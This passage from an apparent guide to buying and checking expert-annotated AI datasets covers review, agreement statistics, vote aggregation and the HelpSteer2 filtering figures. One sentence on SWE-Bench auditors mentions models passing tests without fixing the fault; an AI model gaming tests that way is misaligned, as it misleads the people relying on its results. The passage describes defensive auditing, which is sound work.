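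The second review takes 1,500 hours and costs $150,000. If the second reviewers miss faults independently of the first, the buyer pays about $1,800 for each fault removed. If they miss exactly the same faults, the buyer pays the same total and no more faults are removed. The $1,800 figure assumes that the lawyers repair every fault correctly.

Most pairs of reviewers probably make misses that are neither fully independent nor identical. Two property lawyers with similar training and the same guidelines will both spot a wrong amount, but may both overlook the same unusual court ruling. A buyer can measure the overlap by slipping 50 items with known faults into the queue. If each reviewer misses 15, four or five will get past both when the misses are independent, and all 15 will when they are identical.

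Adding a third or fourth reviewer of the same kind is a poor way to catch errors that the first two both miss. Giving the second reviewer a different job usually helps more.

### Checking an answer or working it out again

In a sighted review, the reviewer sees the creator's answer and decides whether it is right. In blind re-solving, a second expert does the task without seeing that answer, and someone compares the two answers.

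Some of the best evidence on how seeing the first decision affects a second reviewer comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied the readings of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second agreed 67% of the time if they could see that decision and 61% if they couldn't. When the first reader found nothing suspicious, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Differences between the centres probably explain part of the result, because the first readers also recalled slightly fewer women in the group where second readers were blinded, and blinding could not have affected them. Cancer detection rates were about the same in both groups.

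A content creator's answer is arguably more like a decision to recall a patient after medical screening than an all-clear, because it is a definite claim that the reviewer can accept or dispute. A reviewer who sees the answer will probably accept some claims they would not have made themselves.

Independent checking can also add false alarms, which a simple error rate doesn't show. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screens, adding a blind second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or more than six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. On a data project, some disagreements will likewise be the second expert's mistake, and someone has to resolve all of them.

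One person can sometimes make both attempts. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, on trials of a drug against parasitic worms, cites research showing that typing data in twice and comparing the versions prevents far more errors than checking the data by eye. This holds even if one person types both versions, presumably because people rarely make the same slip twice. But a lawyer who misunderstands a clause today will probably misunderstand it next week, so legal judgments need a second lawyer.

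For short questions, blind re-solving is cheap enough to use on every item. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) describes 161 questions about laboratory images, such as photographs of gels and plots of cell counts, built by the vendor Handshake AI. A second expert, and often a third, answered each question without seeing the original answer. An attempt took 16 minutes on average, including a written justification. At $100 an hour, one attempt would cost about $27, and two attempts at every question about $8,600. Another reviewer checked that the image was realistic and contained enough information to answer the question. Reviewers also graded the experts' attempts and some answers from models, then settled the final answer and decided whether to accept a range.

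Lau and colleagues kept a question only if the experts' independent answers matched the original answer or the experts later reached a consensus. Agreement before discussion is stronger evidence than agreement after it, so the provenance record should keep each expert's first answer. The rule can also remove a question that one expert answered correctly and the others got wrong, which may be the kind of hard question a benchmark needs.

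Longer tasks usually call for checking a sample. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents 480 tasks for AI agents in banking, consulting and law. Experts who had neither created nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or metadata in 10% of these, even though every task had already been through several rounds of review. If the other 384 tasks were similar, about 38 of them had such problems too. The team applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset. This works for recurring faults, such as a unit missing from every rubric, but doesn't find isolated ones.

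The exercise also tested the experts' time estimates. They had estimated 1.70 hours per task for the sample, but the people who did the tasks needed 1.37. The estimates were therefore 24% too high, which matters to a buyer who pays by estimated hours. Vidgen and colleagues put the overestimate at 33%, but they compared the sample's actual time with the estimate for the whole benchmark, which was 1.82 hours. The 96 attempts took about 132 hours in total, or $13,200 at $100 an hour. Redoing all 480 tasks would have cost about $66,000.

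In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) used re-solving at two stages. While building each simulated company, they had three to five experts complete a handful of tasks, which exposed contradictions and missing data in the files. After review, independent experts re-solved 20 tasks from scratch. One answer differed from the reference answer, on 3 of that task's 19 rubric criteria, and the team sent the task back for revision. This is reassuring, although with only 20 tasks the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as one in five. The early trial gives more benefit for the effort, because a contradiction in a company's accounts can spoil every task that uses them.

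Blind re-solving reveals little about whether anybody would ask the question in real life, and experts who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer. It is also better suited to tasks whose answers can be compared. Two lawyers who each write a model reply to the shopkeeper will produce different letters, and both may be good.

On the lease order, a blind attempt takes two hours and costs $200, compared with $75 for a sighted review. Re-solving a fifth of the items blind would cost $80,000, which is $70,000 less than a second sighted review of all of them, and would probably reveal more about faults that reviewers share. The other 1,600 items would get only one review, which is reasonable for training data, where the buyer can tolerate some errors, but a test set is usually worth re-solving in full. A cheaper option is to have sighted reviewers write down who pays and how much before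 they open the creator's answer, which takes a few minutes and preserves some of their independence.

### Settling disagreements

When two experts disagree, the project needs a procedure for settling the matter, called adjudication. Of the 46 screening centres in the English trial, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Annotation software often uses the equivalent of a third reader. iMerit describes projects that send an item to a reviewer when the annotators disagree, and the reviewer can see who gave which answer. For matters of judgment, hiding the names is better, at least at first, because a reviewer may defer to the most senior person.

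When two experts disagree because one made an isolated mistake, a third can decide between their answers. If an adjudicator paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to compare two answers about a lease and check the relevant clause, the decision costs $50. When the same disagreement keeps recurring, the guidelines are probably at fault, and a group discussion is worth the extra expense. The *FINCH* team held regular discussions to resolve hard cases and align their standards.

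An hour-long meeting of six lawyers to discuss eight disputed items costs $600, or $75 per item. This is the same as a sighted review, but a decision about what counts as written notice can settle hundreds of later items. The most confident person may persuade everybody else, so participants should write down their answers before the meeting. Afterwards, the project manager should add the decision to the guidelines as a worked example.

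Sometimes both sides of a disagreement have a good case. In a question about a shop, for example, two lawyers may disagree about whether an email counts as written notice. The answer may depend on which state the shop is in, so voting won't settle it. The creator can name the state in the prompt. Other options are to accept both answers in the rubric or to drop the item.

### Checking a rubric

A rubric needs its own review, because an item with a correct reference answer can still reward bad replies. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rubrics for a benchmark of office tasks set in simulated organisations. A language model drafted the rubrics, and a separate model-based review checked them for errors, gaps, overlaps and unjustified restrictions. Human experts also examined 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria and recommended 3,842 edits, removals, mergers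 or splits, about 12 for every 100 criteria. The final benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria.

The reviewer checks correctness by comparing each criterion with the source. Clause 14 requires written notice, so a criterion that gives 2 points for "notice within 30 days" would wrongly give them to a reply that tells the shopkeeper to telephone the landlord. The reviewer checks coverage by listing what a good reply must contain before opening the rubric. If the repair costs $26,000 and the limit is $20,000, the list should include the $6,000 the tenant must pay. A rubric that mentions only the limit could give full marks to a reply that states the limit correctly but gets the tenant's share wrong.

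Adding a criterion for the $6,000 may make a reply lose points twice for one mistake, because a reply that misses the limit will almost certainly get the tenant's share wrong too. If no plausible reply could meet one criterion and fail the other, the reviewer should merge them. Here, a reply could state the limit correctly but fail to subtract it, so there is a case for keeping both criteria and giving the second fewer points.

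Benchek and colleagues required that graders be able to apply each criterion without reading the others. Each criterion also had to cover one fact, include only what the prompt requested, and apply to the final answer instead of the steps. If one criterion covered both facts in "landlord responsible up to $20,000", a reply that got only one right would lose all the points. Judging only the final answer suits accounting better than law, because a shopkeeper who has to argue with a landlord needs the reasons as well as the amount.

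Mercor's course for auditors also covers mismatches between prompt and rubric, and "overspecification". If the shopkeeper asks only who pays, a good reply will lose marks under a criterion that requires the words "clause 14", which the shopkeeper didn't ask for.

Reviewers can then test the rubric on a few replies. The reference answer should get full marks, and in *APEX-Agents*, experts graded the reference answers by hand to confirm this. A good reply with a different structure should also score well, while a fluent reply with one disastrous mistake should not. The lease rubric gives 7 out of 10 to a reply that misses the limit, even though that reply could leave the shopkeeper with an unexpected $6,000 bill. Wei and colleagues had experts rate each criterion's importance on a scale from optional to critical, where failing a critical criterion makes the work essentially unusable. A property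 lawyer might well rate the limit as critical, and the creator would then have to give it more weight.

The experts could also record that they lacked the knowledge or evidence to judge something, and the team did not treat this as approval. More projects should copy this, since a form with only "approve" and "reject" makes uncertain reviewers more likely to approve. But 12 of the final 406 tasks had only model-based review, and the team adapted tasks and rubrics after the experts had finished, without further human review. A buyer should therefore ask whether an expert approved the final wording or an earlier version.

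Programs that grade a model's work need auditors with different skills. Mercor's job advertisement *SWE-Bench Task Auditor* offers $70 to $90 an hour to experienced software engineers who have contributed to open-source projects. The auditors check tasks in which a model has to repair a program. They confirm that the reference repair is correct and that the tests run reliably, then look for ways a model could find the answer in the files or pass the tests without fixing the fault.

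### Language models as checkers

Language models are useful for tedious comparisons. A model can read all 2,000 lease rubrics and find the one that gives the limit as $2,000, or detect two criteria that reward the same fact. *FINCH* used ChatGPT 5.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag possible problems, and a human expert verified every flag. Benchek and colleagues ran an automated check after expert review, and the project team examined the tasks that failed it.

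A person has to check the model's flags because many will be wrong. Suppose 120 of the 2,000 lease items still contain a fault after the first review. A model flags half of those (60), but also 10% of the 1,880 sound items (188), so about three flags in four are wrong. If the vendor changed every flagged item automatically, it would probably damage more items than it repaired. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each flag needs about 41 hours, which costs $4,100, or about $70 per fault found. A second human reviewer costs $1,800 per fault found. These figures are invented, but the gap is wide enough that a model check is worth trying even if it performs much worse than this.

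Models are worse at checking answers they can't work out themselves. The best models Lau and colleagues tested on laboratory images were right 26.5% of the time. A checker that flagged every answer that differed from its own would have flagged nearly three quarters of a set that several experts had already checked. But on *OfficeTown*, GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of the tasks. When a model that strong fails a task, a reviewer has more reason to look for a fault in the task or its rubric.

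Human confirmation is also weaker if people see the model's suggestion first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators labelled quotations. All five agreed on 8% of them without help, and on 38% when the screen already highlighted the model's suggested labels. Annotators who follow the same suggestion will also agree on its mistakes, so higher agreement doesn't mean that the labels were better.

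Correcting a model's output does save time, though. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of how models label emotions in text, two annotators first corrected a model's labels and then labelled without them. Working without them took about 50% longer and produced slightly lower agreement, so the team went back to correcting. That trade-off may be acceptable for quick judgments about emotion, but for the lease order, the reviewer should record a verdict before seeing any flags, then note which clause supports accepting or dismissing each flag.

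The vendor should also require reviewers to check the items without flags, which contain 60 of the 120 remaining faults in the lease example.

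## Measuring whether annotators are right

Reviewers find faults one item at a time, so a buyer needs a measurement to judge a whole set of labels. The most common is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same judgment. It requires little extra labeling, because only some of the items need labels from two people, but it is easy to misinterpret.

### Agreement corrected for chance

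Suppose two annotators read the same 100 replies about leases and mark whether the shopkeeper could safely rely on each one.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 80 | 8 |
| First annotator: no | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 replies. But the first says yes to 88 and the second to 87, and two people who say yes that often would agree on most replies without reading them. By chance alone, both would say yes to 0.88 × 0.87 of the replies and no to 0.12 × 0.13, which adds up to 78%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

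(0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

At least one annotator rejected 20 of the replies, but both rejected only five of them. A buyer who wants to find the unsafe replies should therefore worry about the low figure, despite the 85%.

With a more even mix of replies, the same amount of disagreement gives a higher kappa. If the annotators agreed on 43 yeses and 42 noes and split the other 15 as before, kappa would be 0.70. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair software with a visual interface, two reviewers agreed on 28 of 32 recordings (87.5%) about whether the agent had rechecked its final repair on the screen. That agreement rate is only slightly higher than in the lease example, but kappa was 0.77. A buyer therefore can't compare kappas from two projects without knowing how common each label was, and should ask for the table of counts.

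For ratings on a scale, projects often use quadratically weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also works with larger groups, with any type of scale, and when some annotators have skipped items, as Inel, Draws and Aroyo explain in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023). Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the lease example, the annotators disagree on 15% of the replies. Of their 200 labels, 175 are yes and 25 are no, so two labels drawn at random would differ 22% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32. By convention, an alpha above 0.8 is strong and one near 0.6 is acceptable, though Inel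 and colleagues advise judging each task separately.

Agreement also depends heavily on who does the annotating. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches with the same task and guidelines, largely because different people had annotated them. A single annotator can cause such a gap. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all gave the same label to 62% of the texts in one round. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them and the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 67% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer was probably using a different threshold for stigma, which discussing borderline cases might fix. Vendors should therefore report agreement for every pair of annotators and how often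 each annotator uses each label.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators, like reviewers, can share a mistake. If the guidelines don't mention that clause 14 requires written notice, two annotators may both approve a reply that tells the shopkeeper to telephone the landlord, which raises their agreement even though the label is wrong.

Two annotators can agree on a wrong label even if neither influences the other. If each is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²). Both will be wrong on 4% of items, so about one agreed label in 17 is an error. The proportion is higher when they tend to make the same mistakes.

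*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this tendency in language models. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong label. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 have 2.2 effective votes.

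Human annotators did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. But the comparison is biased in their favor, because the right answer was whatever the majority of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. The formula applies to any group. Five lawyers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and lawyers trained on the same guidelines may well have errors that are this correlated. A buyer needs some answers that didn't come from the annotators to find out whether the annotators are right.

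### Gold items

A gold item is an item whose right answer is already known. The project manager mixes unannounced gold items into the ordinary work and scores each annotator on them. Gold items can reveal a misunderstanding that all the annotators share, unless whoever set the answers shared it too.

A small number of gold items, like a short qualification test, is a poor measure of one annotator's accuracy. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will still get at least 18 out of 20 about one time in five, and one who is right 90% of the time will score below 18 about one time in three. A hundred gold items would separate the two much better, but if one item in 20 is gold, an annotator has to label 2,000 items to see that many. Even seeing 20 gold items means labeling 400 items, which is nearly two weeks' work at ten minutes each.

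Gold items measure a team's accuracy more precisely than a single annotator's. If 20 annotators each answer 20 gold items drawn from a large stock, the buyer has 400 answers. If 85% of those answers are right, the team's accuracy on such items is probably within three or four percentage points of 85%.

People usually choose gold items with an obvious answer, so scores on them may not reflect the quality of work on harder items. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing programs that evaluate AI agents, three annotators compared pairs of results and recorded how sure they were. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Gold items chosen from the first group would make work on the second look better than it is. A better set of gold items includes some hard cases that experts have solved independently and then adjudicated, with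 a separate score for these cases.

The answer key can also be wrong. If eight out of ten otherwise reliable annotators miss the same gold item, a lawyer should check the key before anyone warns those eight. Annotators who talk to each other will learn to recognise the gold items, so the project manager has to keep replacing those items.

Gold items work only for tasks that have a right answer. They can test whether an annotator spots a missing $20,000 limit, but not how well an annotator chooses between two sound letters to the landlord or whether a content creator can write a good rubric.

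### Weighing the votes

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine several annotators' labels for an item into one, and it is often good enough. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Majority voting wastes information when annotators differ in skill. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time says a reply is safe, and two who are right 60% of the time say it isn't. Suppose also that safe and unsafe replies are equally common and that the three annotators err independently. The first vote multiplies the odds that the reply is safe by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each of the other two multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds are then 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, so there is an 80% chance that the outvoted annotator is right.

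In practice nobody knows these accuracies in advance. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates them from the votes. It provisionally treats each item's majority label as correct and tabulates each annotator's errors against those labels. It then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each label is, updates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the results barely change.

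Besides overall accuracy, the tables show how much evidence each kind of verdict provides. An annotator might approve 95% of the safe replies but also 30% of the unsafe ones. A rejection from this person multiplies the odds that a reply is unsafe by 14 (0.70/0.05), while an approval multiplies the odds that it is safe by only about 3 (0.95/0.30).

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid–Skene on simulated annotators with three votes per item. In a pool of five experts and seven mediocre annotators, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. In another pool, where annotators found one label harder than the other, majority voting recovered 79.4% and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. Weighting annotators by their overall reliability did no better than majority voting in either pool, so Dawid–Skene's advantage came from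 estimating separate error rates for each label.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a related method for crowds that include people who don't try. It assumes that each annotator gives the right label with a certain probability, called competence, and otherwise picks from personal habit. If an annotator habitually clicks "A", MACE treats their vote for A as weak evidence and their vote for B as very strong evidence, because B can't have come from the habit. According to *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013), adding some items with known answers makes the results more accurate. Such items also help when there is no majority to start from. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and used human labels to start Dawid–Skene.

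All these methods need annotators to label many of the same items. An annotator who has labelled 20 lease replies may have seen three unsafe ones, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Dawid–Skene also does not account for some items being harder than others, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, though a method called GLAD does.

No weighting scheme fixes a mistake that the annotators share. Kohli estimated how accurate the nine models would have been if they had voted independently. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the models' actual accuracy and that estimate, even when they were given the right answers. *AGORA* (2026), which presents a newer method for combining model judges, acknowledges the same limit and recommends keeping human evaluation where the stakes are high.

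*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that the confidence figures for labels combined by weighted majority vote are miscalibrated, and that a standard correction doesn't fix them. A buyer can use the confidence figures of combined labels to decide which items to check first. Before treating "80%" as a probability, the buyer should have an expert label 50 items with that figure and see whether about 40 of the combined labels match the expert's.

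### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

Few buyers publish how agreement among their annotators changed during a project. NVIDIA did so for HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 people in the United States, supplied by Scale AI, rated replies from language models on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). For an earlier version, NVIDIA had used 200 annotators and one rating per reply.

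This time three annotators rated each reply. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. Replies had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that five people rated about one reply in five. Annotators also rated both replies to a prompt one after the other, because NVIDIA had found that this made the scores more consistent.

At first, the weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as a prompt with unclear instructions. The companies kept only the three ratings that agreed most. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed work by annotators it didn't trust or who often disagreed with the rest. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, NVIDIA dropped prompts for which the remaining helpfulness ratings of either reply differed by more than two points.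 This removed about 10% of the samples, and kappa rose to 0.791. In total, the two companies discarded about half of all annotations. The published dataset has 10,681 prompts with two rated replies each.

Part of this rise is simple arithmetic. If five annotators answer yes or no by tossing a coin, without reading the items, at least three of their votes on each item will be the same. A project that keeps the three most similar votes on each item will then report perfect agreement and a kappa of 1.

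Similarly, any five ratings on a five-point scale, even random ones, include three that lie within two points of each other and would pass NVIDIA's final test. The lowest and highest ratings are at most four points apart, and the middle rating divides that distance in two, so either the lowest three or the highest three must lie within two points of each other. The test still removed some samples, presumably because many had fewer than five usable ratings or because the choice of the three took other scores into account.

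Clearer guidelines and the removal of careless annotators probably helped too, but the published figures don't separate the causes. The two rules about similar ratings could have removed at most about a fifth of the annotations, since keeping three of an average of 3.41 ratings per sample on 90% of the samples leaves 79%. Most of the discarded annotations were therefore removed for other reasons, perhaps because Scale AI excluded some annotators entirely.

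*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a companion dataset, shows how much selecting among existing votes can raise agreement. When the annotators rated the replies, they also scored which of the two was better, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Kappa for these raw votes was 0.489. The team kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were more than two points apart. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which are four points apart, so the pair is dropped. Kappa rose to 0.843, then to 0.878 when the team also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. The guidelines did not change and nobody voted again, but kappa rose by more than it had for helpfulness over the whole HelpSteer2 effort.

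The kappa for coherence reached only 0.43 after all the filtering. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so most replies were near the top of the scale and, as with the 85 agreed lease replies, there was little variation for annotators to agree about. A buyer who rejected the coherence ratings because of a low kappa might be blaming the annotators for an effect of consistently coherent replies.

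This kind of filtering is defensible for training data, since a model may learn more from clear cases. An open model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better reply in 88.8% of cases in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 66.1% for the same model trained on the earlier version of the dataset. The replies in the new dataset also came from stronger models, so not all of the gain is due to cleaner ratings. The kappa of 0.791 describes only the ratings that were kept after filtering, so a buyer can't use it to predict how often two of Scale AI's annotators will agree on a new reply.

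### Agreement that was bound to rise

Other projects remove annotators until agreement reaches a target. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five crowdworkers how long a tweet's author would stay in a city. For each batch, they dropped the worker with the lowest MACE competence and recalculated alpha, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average was 0.68. Removing workers this way will almost always raise alpha to the target, so reaching it is weak evidence that the remaining labels are right.

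Dropping items can raise measured agreement, just as dropping annotators can. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), nine assessors judged 253 machine-written subject lines for messages to a counselling service. Alpha was too low, so the researchers removed the lines with the least agreement until it reached 0.70, leaving 137 lines. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a figure calculated after such removal excludes the most difficult and ambiguous cases. Those cases will still occur when a model is in use.

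Selection can also remove honest people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets in which the organisers had already identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task. In one, 123 people, 19 of them (15%) spammers, had each rated the same 350 pieces of potentially harmful language. The researchers ranked everyone by three quality scores, including MACE competence and average kappa with the others, then removed people from the bottom. Removing only the lowest 2 to 4% gave the best results. Beyond about 5%, the methods increasingly removed people who disagreed in good faith, and the average ratings drifted away from those of the genuine annotators. In the second dataset, a survey of crowdworkers' opinions, removing people never identified spammers better than removing nobody.

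The methods did badly because they treat unusual answers as a sign of spam. But the spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, and someone who always clicks the most popular answer quite often agrees with other people.

A buyer can avoid most of this confusion by setting aside a random sample of 100 items before the work starts. Two randomly chosen annotators label the sample, and nobody removes any labels, annotators or items from it, even if the rest of the data is filtered. At $100 an hour and ten minutes per item, the second set of labels costs about $1,700. The vendor then reports kappa for both the sample and the delivered data, along with the number of annotations discarded before delivery.

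### Two vendors, two patterns of rating

Agreement within one vendor's team can also hide a habit that the whole team shares. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 pairs of replies, which annotators compared on the same scale from −3 to 3. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for prompts in 13 languages other than English. After the same kind of filtering as before, weighted kappa was between 0.857 and 0.897 in every part.

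The ratings in all three of Scale AI's parts formed two peaks, near −2 and 2, so annotators usually found one reply clearly better. But in Translated's part, there was a single peak near zero.

NVIDIA's researchers offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgments, while Translated's annotators hedged more. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations from before April 2023, when users expected less of chatbots, so the replies may have differed less in quality.

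Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their ratings have two peaks, while the HelpSteer2-Preference ratings have one peak even though Scale AI supplied the annotators. Perhaps Scale AI changed its training between the projects, or perhaps programming answers differ more clearly because code either works or doesn't. Sending the same few hundred pairs to both vendors would be a direct test.

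The difference matters because some training methods use the strength of a preference. One formula in HelpSteer2-Preference multiplies the penalty for a wrong prediction by the strength of the rating, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". If one vendor's annotators use stronger words, the model will learn more from their items for no good reason. A buyer with two vendors should compare how often each vendor's annotators choose each point on the scale before merging the data.

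### Error or difference of opinion

For a long time, most researchers who built datasets assumed that disagreement between annotators meant somebody was wrong, and they used majority votes to remove what they saw as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how that assumption came under attack. Aroyo and Welty argued that annotators often disagree because an item is ambiguous. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people continued to disagree about what a sentence implies as researchers collected more ratings, which wouldn't happen if the disagreement were only noise. Supporters of perspectivism want to keep the different labels. In the weak version, described in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), a project only preserves them. In the strong version, developers also use them to train and test models.

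The lease order has both kinds of disagreement. If one lawyer says the landlord's limit is $20,000 and another says $2,000, one of them has misread the clause. But if one prefers a three-sentence reply and the other prefers a full page with headings, both may be right about what they would want as a shopkeeper.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that most disagreement in preference data is of the second kind. The researchers obtained the individual votes behind HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out, and behind MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs on which every preference was slight or a tie. They strongly preferred opposite replies in 15% and 11% of pairs, respectively. The researchers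 read samples drawn from all the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes for one pair. Length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of those in MultiPref. Format, personal taste and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Factual errors and other defects in the replies played a part in only 24% and 14%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences instead of annotators' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) builds on this result to argue that developers should keep all the labels in preference data, because a single consensus label erases real differences in what people value.

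The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The samples were small, with 100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to test them, and the three researchers who sorted the pairs reached a kappa of only about 0.6. More importantly, they looked for reasons why people might disagree, which may not be the reasons the annotators had. If one reply was long and the other short, the researchers could not tell whether an annotator who chose the short one preferred short replies or clicked at random.

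A more convincing way to separate the two is to ask the annotators again. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each made sense. If an annotator rejected every explanation they had given for a label, the researchers counted that label as an error.

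The result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. On 188 of the 500 items, at least one label was an error in the judgment of the annotator who had given it, so mistakes were common. But removing these labels lowered the average number of different labels per item only from about 1.8 to 1.5, so most of the variety remained. Removing them also raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted, but that further rise is partly another case of selecting for agreement. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake. And the researchers had chosen items on which people were known to disagree, so errors and real differences are probably both rarer in ordinary data.

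The two rounds took about 41 hours per annotator, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four. That is too much time for a whole dataset but practical for a sample of disputed items.

Patterns in how annotators disagree are cheaper clues to whether they are right. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators decided whether online comments told a story, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.40. The researchers ranked the annotators by how often they saw a story and found that some were consistently stricter than others. Random clicking wouldn't produce such a stable pattern, although a misread rule could. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to divide the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general bias, momentary slips, and the way a particular person reads a particular item. The model can also indicate whether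 a task fits the idea of one right answer or of several.

Keeping every vote doesn't help much if the training method can't use it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell pairs of replies that divided the annotators from pairs on which they agreed. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model trained on majority votes scored 0.46, and one trained on all the individual votes scored 0.44. An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single number, so it can't distinguish five people who all find one reply slightly better from three who love it and two who hate it. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply. It scored 0.62, which is better but still far from reliable, and was just as good at predicting which reply people preferred.

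For tests, the same researchers recommend removing items that divide people. They looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades the replies. In 21 of them, annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, and the grading model always favored compliance. A model that refused would have lost points for following a policy that many annotators supported. Even people who value disagreement may therefore want to move disputed items out of a test that produces a single score and into a separate set.

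On the lease order, the project manager can sort disagreements by subject. Disputes about the limit, the notice period or the sum the tenant owes go to adjudication, and the file records one answer. The file keeps every vote on tone, length and layout. When it isn't clear which kind a dispute is, the annotators can label the item again a few weeks later without seeing their first answers. The contract should require the vendor to deliver the individual votes along with the final labels, because a buyer who receives only the majority label can't check later whether the minority was right.

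## Deciding whether to accept a delivery

The vendor usually delivers the 2,000 lease items with a review history and some agreement figures, but the buyer still has to decide whether to pay for them. Having an independent lawyer spend 45 minutes on every item would cost $150,000. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would cost $7,500 and is often enough to decide, as long as both sides have agreed on what the lawyer is looking for.

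### What counts as a fault

*All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for Minitab's statistical software, distinguishes a defect, which is a single fault, from a defective, which is an item that fails. A rubric that gives the wrong limit, omits the notice period and misspells "landlord" has three defects but is one defective item. The contract has to specify which the buyer counts, because ten defects in a sample could come from ten defective items or from three. The calculations below use the number of defective items.

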